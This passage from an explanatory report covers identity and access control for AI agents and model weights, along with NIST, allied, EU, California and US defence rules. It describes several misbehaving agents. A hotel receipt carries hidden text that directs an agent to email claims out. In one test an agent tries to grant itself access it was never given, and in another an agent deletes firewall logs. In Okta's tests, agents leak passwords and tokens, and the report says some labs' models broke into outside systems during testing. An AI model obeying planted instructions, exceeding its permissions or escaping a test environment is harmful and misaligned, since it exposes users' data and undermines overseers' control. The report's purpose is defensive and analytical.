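Cancelling the tokens did not cancel the passwords and keys in the copied records, so affected companies had to search their own Salesforce data for these secrets and replace each one they found.

*Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*, a summary by the law firm McDermott Will & Schulte, says Salesloft confirmed that the intruders had access to its development platform between March and June 2025 and stole the tokens. If they took the tokens by the end of June, the tokens still worked more than five weeks later.

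Drift had its own identity inside its customers' Salesforce systems. After the thefts, this allowed Google to tell customers to look for unusual activity by the "Drift connection user", and Salesforce to cancel all of Drift's tokens together. But that identity could read far more records than Drift needed to talk with one website visitor. Giving an agent its own identity does little to limit a theft unless its permissions are also narrow and short-lived.

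### NIST's concept paper

In February 2026, the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), a part of NIST that builds example security systems from commercial products, published *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), which asks how companies should identify agents and limit what they do. Some of its questions have no settled answer, such as how to apply least privilege to an agent when nobody can fully predict which actions it will need. An agent might also combine several harmless records into an answer that its user should not see.

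They proposed trying six existing standards:

| Standard | Its use for an agent |
|---|---|
| OAuth 2.0 and 2.1 | Tokens that limit what the agent may do |
| OpenID Connect | Sign-in tokens that identify the user |
| SPIFFE, with its software SPIRE | Cryptographic identities for running programs |
| SCIM | Creating, updating and removing agent identities across many systems |
| Next Generation Access Control | Detailed access rules that can change after an event |
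| Model Context Protocol (MCP) | Connections between agents and tools, with OAuth for authorisation |

The first version covered agents used inside companies for office work, security analysis and software development. It left outside agents from untrusted sources for later.

Comments closed on 2 April. Ryan Galluzzo, who co-wrote the paper, said NIST received about 650 emailed responses, most with dozens of pages attached, according to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*. More respondents wanted to adapt current standards than to replace them. NIST also decided to cover agents that serve consumers.

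NIST had separately asked for advice on agent security in general. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) found a consensus among the replies that NIST's digital identity guidelines are the right foundation but are incomplete for agents.

*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) reviews about 80 sources and argues for starting again, concluding that extending systems designed for humans will fail. A model can respond differently to the same input, so checking its credential does not establish what it will do. Anyone with its weights can run many copies at once, and by default it keeps no memory between sessions. South concludes more narrowly that OAuth 2.1 works well inside one organisation while the user is present, but may fall short when agents cross organisations or keep working after the user has left. South's view fits the evidence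 better for ordinary office tasks, which existing standards can already handle.

The project has since produced advice but not yet the practice guide it promised. NIST's August 2026 post, *Back to the Future*, warns that old mistakes, such as shared passwords and keys that never expire, are recurring in early agents. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) followed on 27 October with ten principles. According to Biometric Update's summary, *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, each agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, with minimal and temporary access and a log that it cannot alter. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet every principle.

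NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* lists a published summary of the comments and invites further feedback on a rolling basis. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term that a September 2026 executive order requires federal agencies to use for AI.) FedScoop's *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI* reports that in September the centre also outlined a demonstration in which agents would work in a software development system.

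### One expense claim, step by step

Suppose Maya, who works for the online shop, asks an agent to claim back an $84 train fare. With existing standards, the company could handle the request like this:

1. Maya signs in through the company's single sign-on. OpenID Connect, which is built on OAuth, supplies a token that identifies her.
2. The agent proves its own identity. SPIRE checks properties of the running program and issues it a short-lived credential. This is a workload identity, tied to that one running program.
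3. The agent reads the receipt and drafts the claim. A screen that the agent does not control shows Maya the details, and she confirms them with a passkey, a sign-in key stored on her phone.
4. The agent sends Maya's token and its own credential to the company's authorisation server and asks for a narrower token. The server checks that Maya may file claims, that this agent may file them for employees, and that the request matches what she confirmed.
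5. The server issues the new token, and the agent submits it with the claim.
6. The expense system verifies the token, compares it with the claim and accepts the claim once. If the reply gets lost and the agent tries again, the system returns the original claim number and does not create a second claim.

The new token contains these limits:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Employee | Maya |
| Acting program | Expenses agent |
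| Accepted by | The expense system only |
| Permitted action | Submit one claim |
| Amount | At most $84 |
| Payee | Maya's registered bank account |
| Expiry | Five minutes after issue |

Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn't give an AI agent unlimited authority* describes a similar process for a request to view a dashboard and names the two OAuth extensions involved. Token Exchange lets the agent act for Maya while remaining identifiable as itself. Rich Authorization Requests let it ask for one action on one resource instead of a broad permission. The company still has to write the policy, and the expense system has to enforce the limits in the token.

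If *U* is the set of actions Maya may take, *A* the set this agent may take for any employee, and *T* the set this task needs, the token should permit only the actions in all three sets, *U* ∩ *A* ∩ *T*. Maya may also approve her team's claims, so approval is in *U*. The company has left approval out of *A*, so the agent cannot approve a claim even when it works for a manager.

The log should record Maya as the person who authorised the claim and the agent as the program that submitted it, along with what Maya saw on screen, the amount submitted, the time and the result. It should also record refusals, because an attempt to claim $840 with this token would fail but might be the first sign that something had misled the agent.

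Someone who stole this token would have five minutes to submit one claim of up to $84, payable to Maya, whereas the Drift thief could copy customer records for at least ten days. The company could also use Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, a method NIST recommends that ties a token to a private key the agent holds. A copied token is useless without the key, though an intruder who controls the agent's machine may be able to use both.

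#### When one agent asks another

The expenses agent might pass part of the job to a second agent, such as one that converts foreign currency. That agent needs the amount and the date, but not permission to file a claim. Each time an agent delegates authority, the new permissions should be a subset of its own, so that no later agent can do something Maya did not authorise.

OAuth handles the first handover well, but Otsuka and colleagues found no deployed standard for verifying a longer chain. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of recent work, describes some research systems that can already prevent a later agent from widening its permissions, using tokens that a holder can restrict further but cannot expand. Withdrawing permission is harder when several people use the same agent. VERA, a system in the survey, withdraws a single link in the chain but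 keeps the shared agent available as long as another valid authorisation leads to it.

### The authorisation rules of the Model Context Protocol

The agent would probably reach the expense system through MCP, whose initial design had no authentication. South reports that MCP's developers later chose OAuth 2.1, with a mandatory protection called Proof Key for Code Exchange (PKCE).

PKCE protects the step in which a user approves a connection. The authorisation server sends the program a one-time code to exchange for a token, and a thief who intercepts the code could try to exchange it first. With PKCE, the program generates a secret and sends only its hash at the start. It must later send the secret itself to exchange the code, so a thief cannot get a token with the code alone.

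MCP also recommends that tool servers leave sign-in and permission decisions to a separate authorisation server. A company can then manage its agents through the single sign-on it already uses, and employees do not have to approve every tool individually. This advice is harder to follow on the open internet, where an agent and a server may have had no earlier contact. For those cases, MCP used dynamic client registration, in which an unknown program registers itself and receives credentials. South considers this a critical security flaw because it creates large numbers of anonymous clients.

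Zhou and Zhang also say that MCP's standard permissions are coarse. A permission to submit expense claims would let the agent submit any claim for any amount, and the $84 limit has to come from an extension or the expense system. The SANS Institute adds that MCP does not cover how a company stores its OAuth credentials or decides which agents get them. A company could follow MCP's rules exactly and still have its stored tokens stolen, as Salesloft did.

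### Three ways to give an agent access

Most companies use a simpler design than the expense claim's. Otsuka and colleagues cite figures showing that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as principals in their own right, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys. Others let agents use an employee's credentials.

Letting the agent use the employee's credentials is quick and needs no new accounts, and the agent cannot open anything that the employee could not. This may be good enough for a programmer who runs a coding agent on a laptop and checks its work. NIST objects that the agent gets access to everything the employee can reach, and that nobody can tell from the log which of them acted. A sandbox, an isolated space with access to only chosen files and commands, reduces the excess access but does not help identify who acted.

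A shared service account suits jobs that run without a user, such as a nightly search for duplicate claims, and gives administrators only one account to manage. AWS's *Agent identity and permission management* distinguishes agents that do such jobs, which a schedule, an alarm or another agent may start, from those that act for a particular person. A shared account is riskier when employees can also give the agent instructions, because the account then needs access to everyone's claims. A support chatbot that can read every customer's orders has the same weakness.

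Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* (2026) describes a remedy from specialists at the SANS Institute and AWS, in which the application enforces the user's own permissions when it retrieves records, before any record reaches the model.

An agent with its own identity and delegated rights leaves the clearest record, and the company can cut it off without locking Maya out. This option also takes the most work, because the company needs an authorisation server and an expense system that can apply limits on amounts, and it must keep track of many more identities. Otsuka and colleagues cite an analysis of 27 million non-human identities that found 144 for every human one, before most companies had given agents their own.

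| Design | What a misled agent could reach | Who appears in the log | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses Maya's credentials | Everything Maya can open | Maya | A personal tool in a sandbox |
| Shared service account | Every employee's claims | The account | Scheduled work without a user |
| Own identity, delegated rights | One claim of up to $84 | Maya and the agent | Actions on someone's behalf |

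The last design is worth the extra work for anything that moves money or changes records. A company whose old expense system accepts only a password can still get part of the benefit by putting a separate program between the agent and the system. Zhou and Zhang describe a research design in which this program keeps the password, so the agent never has it. The program checks each operation against what the user approved and carries it out itself.

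### The confused deputy

A "confused deputy" is a trusted program that someone tricks into misusing its permissions. The term comes from a case the computer scientist Norm Hardy described in 1988. A compiler, a program that translates code, had permission to write to a system folder that also held the billing records. A user without that permission named the billing file as the place to store the compiler's output, and the compiler overwrote the records.

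Prompt injection can do the same to an agent. Suppose Maya forwards a hotel receipt that contains hidden text telling the agent to email all recent claims to an outside address. The agent uses the shared service account and has an email tool. If it follows the instruction, every authentication check succeeds, because the agent is genuine, its credential is valid and the request comes from the right machine. Otsuka and colleagues write that a workload identity authenticates "the container and not the content". It verifies which program sent the request, but not the receipt that prompted it.

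Zhou and Zhang distinguish information that may influence a decision from information that may authorise one. The receipt can show that the room cost $210, but it cannot authorise sending anyone's claims anywhere. A model cannot reliably tell data from instructions, so software outside the model has to enforce this distinction.

An agent can also overstep when no attacker is involved. The opinion piece with the dashboard example describes a test in which someone mentioned that the dashboard's owner was away and the deadline was the next day. The agent was supposed to file a request for access but tried to grant the access directly, although nobody had told it to.

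Okta, which sells identity software, spent several months in 2026 trying to trick agents built on the open-source platform OpenClaw. According to SC Media's *Phishing the agent*, researchers asked one agent to fill in a form for a made-up business, and it entered all the passwords and keys it held. Another refused to reveal a token in a chat but then posted a screenshot that showed it. A third handed over a refresh token and only afterwards warned that someone should revoke it. The article gives no success rates, so these cases don't establish how often such failures happen.

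Even a high rate of resisting planted instructions would be weak protection. If an agent ignores all 1,000 planted instructions in a test, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, an attacker who sent 1,000 similar receipts would have a 95% chance of at least one success. The $84 limit applies to every attempt, whatever the model does. Zhou and Zhang therefore recommend that evaluations cover which unauthorised actions an agent could still take, as well as how it behaved.

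### How far narrow permissions and approval help

The guidance from SANS and AWS warns against giving one agent all three of access to sensitive data, contact with the outside world and exposure to untrusted text. The expenses agent needs to read receipts and claims, so the company should take away its email tool. If the agent then followed the hidden instruction in the hotel receipt, it would have no obvious way to send anything out. The guidance also recommends refusing every tool call unless a rule expressly allows it, and calls this the most important design choice for securing agents.

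An agent with narrow permissions can still get its permitted actions wrong. An injected instruction could make it file Maya's fare under the wrong project or change the draft before she sees it. If the confirmation screen shows $184 and Maya taps without reading, the authorisation server will issue a valid token for $184. After that, only Maya or a later check against the receipt can catch the mistake.

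People read approval requests carefully only if they rarely receive them. If agents sent each of 500 employees 40 requests a day, and each took 15 seconds to read properly, reading them would take ten minutes per person and about 83 hours a day across the company. Many employees would start approving requests without reading them. NIST compares this with attacks in which criminals send a person repeated login prompts until they accept one. If only payments above $50 and changes of bank account needed approval, and each employee received one such request a day, the total would fall to about two hours.

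SANS and AWS recommend a similar division. A person reviews every high-impact action, however confident the model is, and low-impact actions run unattended if confidence is high. NIST mentions another option, in which the user approves a plan for a series of actions once. This interrupts the user less, but the user has to judge the steps before the agent takes them.

An approval also needs protection from the agent. If the agent can press the confirmation button, the record doesn't prove that Maya consented, so the example requires her passkey. MCP's elicitation feature lets a user supply extra information during a task. An agent could use it to ask for a password and then sign in as the user. MCP's rules warn against requesting sensitive information this way.

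Circumstances can change between approval and action. If the expense system is down overnight, Maya's claim may wait in a queue while she changes her bank account or leaves the company. The five-minute token will have expired by morning, so the agent must request a new one from the authorisation server, which can then check whether Maya still works there and where the money should go.

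## What governments require: control lists and laws

Security agencies in five countries recommend short-lived credentials like the one Maya's agent used, but cannot make companies adopt them. NIST's standards are more detailed, but an organisation has to follow them only if a law, a contract or its own rules require it. Laws carry penalties, but the AI security duties now in force fall mainly on developers of the largest models.

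### Advice from the allied agencies

The NSA's *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024) is joint guidance from seven agencies in the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. It is for organisations that run a model developed by someone else on their own premises or in a private cloud. It covers the online shop if the shop runs an open-weight model on its own servers, but not if it only rents a model that another company runs. The guidance therefore leaves out companies that only rent a model, which are the usual victims of API key theft.

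Its main measures for access are:

- Only a small set of privileged users can reach the weights, and two of them must act together.
- The organisation encrypts stored weights, outputs and logs, and keeps the encryption keys in a hardware security module.
- Everyone signs in with a form of multifactor authentication that resists phishing, and administrators use separate, specially protected computers.
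- The weights are stored in an isolated zone, and any interface to them returns only the data a task needs.
- Staff can immediately block a suspicious user or, in a major incident, cut every incoming connection to the model.

The agencies also recommend that outside experts audit the system and try to break into it before it goes live. They advise the deployer to require a threat model from the model's developer. Nobody checks whether organisations follow these recommendations, and the agencies acknowledge that some measures won't suit every environment.

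On 1 May 2026, CISA (2026) announced further guidance from the same agencies, except the FBI, on AI agents. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) recommends giving each agent its own cryptographic identity and keeping a register of approved agents. It also recommends that systems refuse any agent or key not on the register, that credentials expire when the job ends, and that agents be unable to change their own permissions.

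One of its examples is a customer support agent whose permissions the system checks only at start-up. An intruder takes over a scheduling tool that the agent uses. Because the agent still relies on the start-up check, the intruder can reach account functions and then the agents that handle billing and refunds. The agencies recommend that a central service recheck authorisation for every request. In another example, an employee outside the IT department asks an agent to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it to. The remedy is to require a person's approval for any request to delete logs, and to give agents no write access to logs.

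The agencies advise using agents only for low-risk tasks that involve nothing sensitive. An agent that pays refunds would probably exceed that limit. The agencies also describe approval rules for high-stakes actions, presumably because they expect many companies to go further than they advise. They recommend regular outside reviews of systems with powerful permissions, but warn that gaps in current evaluation methods can make it nearly impossible to validate an agent's security reliably.

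### How NIST adapts one control to AI

NIST's Special Publication 800-53 is a catalogue of security and privacy controls for all kinds of information systems. US federal agencies must use it for their own systems. Many of its controls contain blanks for the organisation to fill in. For example, one part of the least-privilege control requires an organisation to decide who may use its security functions but leaves the list of functions blank. For companies that sell cloud services to the US government, FedRAMP's *Access Control* fills in that blank with "all functions not publicly accessible".

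An overlay is a set of such adjustments for one type of technology or use. According to NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases*, overlay writers can select controls from the catalogue, modify them, add guidance and fill in blanks. In January NIST (2026) published an outline of its first AI overlay, which includes a version of control AC-6, on least privilege. STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5* reproduces the control's general text.

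| | General catalogue | Draft AI version |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | Allow only the access needed for assigned tasks | The same |
| Principals | Users, and processes acting for them | People, services, models, pipelines and AI agents |
| Advice on identities | Consider extra roles and accounts where necessary | Consider a separate identity for each training pipeline, serving program and monitoring agent |
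| Advice on programs | No more privilege than the organisation's work requires | Limit service accounts to specific datasets, model files and computing resources |

An assessor could already have used the general text to object to the credential that Hugging Face shared among many clusters. The AI version makes this objection easier to raise because it recommends separate identities for programs. But the recommendation appears only in the discussion that accompanies the requirement, and it says only to "consider" separate identities. A company that considered them and decided against them could still argue that it had met the control.

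This outline is for predictive AI, such as programs that forecast machine failures or sort job applications, not for chatbots. It builds on NIST's standard controls for a system of moderate importance, so an organisation needs to have those in place first. It adds further controls, including protection against people extracting information about a model through ordinary use.

NIST plans separate volumes for generative AI, for agents and for AI developers, but the project is behind its original schedule. NIST first aimed to publish a draft for comment early in the fiscal year that began in October 2025. In its January outline, it moved the draft to the quarter ending in June 2026 and planned to finish the whole series in 2027 if resources allowed. On 20 October 2026, the project's page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (2026), still listed the January outline as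 its latest text.

The page also announced that day that the overlays' name had changed from "Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems" to "Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems", to follow the executive order of 29 September on terminology. The planned content did not change, so the term "super intelligence system" here includes programs that sort job applications. Earlier documents keep the old name, so a search for the overlays needs both.

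NIST does not inspect the organisations that use its publications, and says they may adopt as many or as few of the overlays' suggestions as they like. Anyone who wants to make the overlays compulsory, such as a government department buying software, has to write them into a contract or rule and arrange for someone to check compliance.

### The EU's duty of "adequate" security

The European Union's AI Act imposes a security duty on providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning models capable enough to cause harm on a large scale. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55* reproduces the requirement that they "ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. The article does not mention weights or specify who may have access to them. The European Commission's *Recital 115* explains that the protection should last for the model's entire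 life cycle where appropriate, and suggests securing the weights and controlling physical and digital access. Recitals help courts interpret a law but do not create duties.

The Act does not require outside review either. Providers must test their models against attack, but the European Commission's *Recital 114* allows internal or independent external testing, "as appropriate".

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is more specific than the EU AI Act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes it as a voluntary tool for complying with the Act. Article 55 of the Act lets providers rely on such codes to demonstrate compliance. The Commission says the safety and security chapter is relevant only to the few providers with the most advanced models.

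According to ASIS International, a provider that follows the code keeps a secure register of every device and location that holds the weights of an unreleased model. It prevents people from copying the weights to unmanaged devices, and protects them in storage and in transit. Only staff who need to be there may enter the data centres, and the provider regularly inspects the sites for unauthorised people and equipment. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) also lists protection against insiders. RAND's security levels SL2 and SL3 contain similar measures.

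Each provider that signs the code sets its own "Security Goal", stating which attackers it means to keep out, whereas RAND's levels specify which attackers the defences should stop. Two signatories could therefore both follow the code while protecting their weights against very different attackers.

The code also requires providers to have independent outside evaluators test their models. *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an article on Kris Yotam's wiki, says a provider is exempt if it can show that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, or if it cannot find a qualified evaluator. These evaluations examine what the model can do and how it behaves, so they might not reveal that a contractor's account could copy the model's files.

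A July 2026 amendment to the EU AI Act postponed some duties but not those in Article 55. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) gives the new dates for high-risk systems, which have their own cybersecurity duties.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of general-purpose model providers, including Article 55 |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to enforce those duties |
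| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses, such as recruitment |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI built into regulated products |

The Commission's AI Office checks compliance with Article 55. JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies to combat deepfakes* (2026) reports that officials can request technical records, examine models, question staff and order changes. Employees can report suspected violations confidentially. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports that 40 of the office's 140 staff work on AI safety, a small number for overseeing the world's largest developers. The EU's cybersecurity agency provides some support.

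### The inquiries into Anthropic and OpenAI

The Commission first used these powers after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. In the same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three organisations during security tests. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reports that both companies briefed the Commission before the public learned of the incidents.

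In August the Commission sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026). The Commission did not name the companies. A spokesman said most of the questions concerned safety and copyright, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). In October the Commission sent further requests to Anthropic and OpenAI about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*.

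On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. As of that report, it had neither opened formal proceedings nor found that either company broke the law.

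It may be hard to show that the Act applies. The unofficial guide artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces a definition that excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. A Commission official told reporters that the rules do not cover testing but begin to apply if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Lawyers for the companies could reply that the definition depends on whether the company has put the model on the market, and that a break-in does not count as doing so.

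Bloomberg's sources also described an argument that the incidents show a failure to assess risks during internal research. Article 55 gives this some support because it covers risks from a model's development as well as its sale and use. But it applies only to models that meet the definition, so the same exemption is a problem for this argument too. The Commission's case would be much simpler for any tested model that the company was already selling in the EU.

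Article 55's security clause also fits these incidents poorly, because it requires protecting the model, and the people at risk here were outsiders whom the model could harm. The duty to reduce large-scale risks fits better. Access control matters to both duties, since a test machine with no route to the internet makes it harder for a thief to take weights out and for a model under test to reach another company's servers.

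### California's rule on published promises

*California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) applies its main duties to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. It took effect on 1 January 2026. These developers must publish a framework describing, among other things, how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorised changes or transfers by insiders and outsiders. The law does not specify what that security should be, and according to the California State Assembly's analysis, the bill sets no particular standards for these disclosures.

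The developer must still comply with the framework it has published. If it promises there that two people will approve every access to the weights, but one engineer can reach them alone, California's attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation. No other official can bring such a case. The law may encourage vague frameworks, because a developer that promises less is less likely to violate its own framework.

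The requirement to publish changes limits this a little. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic narrowed the group of insiders that its ASL-3 standard covers shortly before activating the standard in May 2025. It would now have to publish its reasons for such a change if the change was material. Developers may redact details to protect their security, but they must keep the full text for five years and, as far as security permits, describe what kind of information they removed and why.

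The framework must also describe how the developer uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the measures against them. When the developer releases a model, it must summarise the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. SB 53 does not require an outside inspection of the controls on the weights.

### Security as a condition of defence contracts

The US Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) is part of the yearly defence authorisation act, which became law on 18 December 2025. It requires the secretary of defense to develop a security framework for AI that the Defense Department acquires from companies. The framework must cover risks from theft, tampering, insiders and the supply chain. Protected technology expressly includes model weights, along with source code, training data and details of the methods used to build the system.

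Contractors that develop, deploy, store or host such systems will have to follow the framework. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI* (2026) explains that the department must write it into its purchasing rules and its existing programme for certifying contractors' security. Section 1513 does not itself require an outside review of each AI system, but the certification programme already uses outside assessors for some contractors.

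The strictest requirements, for the most capable systems, must provide protection similar to that of the government's own national security systems. If the Defense Department buys a model that a developer also sells to the public, a thief could take the same weights from a less protected commercial server. The developer would therefore have to protect both copies equally or give the department a different model.

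Congress also told the department to weigh the security benefits against the drawbacks of slowing AI development. The section sets no deadline for the framework. It required only a progress update to the defence committees within 180 days, by 16 June 2026. Lawfare reports that another part of the act directs the NSA's AI Security Center to write guidance on protecting advanced AI from theft or sabotage by states.

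### One theft under five sets of rules

Suppose a foreign agency copies the weights of a large US developer's newest model, and the developer finds out a month later. Nobody has been hurt. The developer sells its models in Europe and has signed the EU's code. Its duties would vary considerably:

| Text | Must it report the theft? | Possible penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Allied guidance | No | None |
| NIST overlay | No | None, unless a law or contract adopts it |
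| EU AI Act and code | Probably, within five days | Up to 3% of yearly sales if its protection was inadequate |
| California SB 53 | No | Up to $1 million per violation if it broke its own framework |
| US defence act, section 1513 | Depends on its contracts | Depends on its contracts |

BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* gives the five-day limit for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach. California counts the theft of weights as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. Otherwise the developer does not have to tell the state, even though the thief has a permanent copy and any injury might come years later. A bill introduced in the US Congress would count any theft of weights as an incident for contractors that supply frontier models to the Defense Department.

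The penalties differ just as widely. For a developer with $50 billion in yearly sales, a 3% penalty is $1.5 billion, while California's maximum for one violation is $1 million, or 0.002% of sales. Both penalties require showing that the developer had inadequate security or broke a promise. A theft alone does not prove either, since the strongest states might defeat even good defences.

### Passing a checklist and staying secure

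A shared list of controls makes reviews easier to compare. Trail of Bits and NCC Group examined the same WhatsApp system and often graded the same flaw differently. Comparing two suppliers is harder still, but if both must answer the same questions about who can reach the model weights, the buyer can at least see which one has no answer. Lists also help catch basic mistakes, which many of the attacks in 2026 exploited. An inspector with a one-page list would have noticed a model server without a password or a cloud key with no expiry date.

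An organisation can pass such an inspection and still be open to attack, because a control may exist without working. For example, Meta's private processing system verified its model files, but at first a failed check did not stop the main service. An assessor who asked whether the system verified those files would still have recorded a pass.

Sampling is another weakness. Suppose the shop has 200 service accounts, one of which was mistakenly given permission to copy the weights, and an assessor inspects 20 at random. The assessor has a 90% chance (180/200) of missing that account. A script that tries to read the weights with each account would find it in minutes, but an assessor who only has to confirm that the shop reviews its permissions may never run such a script.

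Deciding how specific a requirement should be is harder. A flexible framework lets each organisation decide how to reach a goal, while a prescriptive one names the measure. Limits on outbound data, which divided RAND's experts, are an example. If a flexible rule required "appropriate" limits, a developer could claim to comply with a limit so loose that a thief could take the weights in an evening. A prescriptive rule strict enough to make the theft take months could disrupt researchers' ordinary work.

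The EU Act and SB 53 are near the flexible end. The allied guidance lists many specific measures but is voluntary. RAND's levels combine the two approaches by tying a list of measures to a stated class of attacker, so a reviewer can check whether the measures are present and whether they would stop that attacker. This makes it harder to pass a review by choosing an easy goal, but RAND's lists will become outdated as attackers find new methods.

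Regulators could let developers choose their own security controls but require strict evidence that they work. A developer could set its own limit on outbound data, but it would have to let an outside team try to move a dummy file the size of the model weights past that limit, and report how long the attempt took and when staff noticed. It could also choose its own approval process, which the team would test by trying to reach the dummy file with one person's credentials. Such tests cost more than a questionnaire, and a published failure could help attackers, so the developer might give the full results only to the regulator. The regulator would then need enough specialists to judge them.
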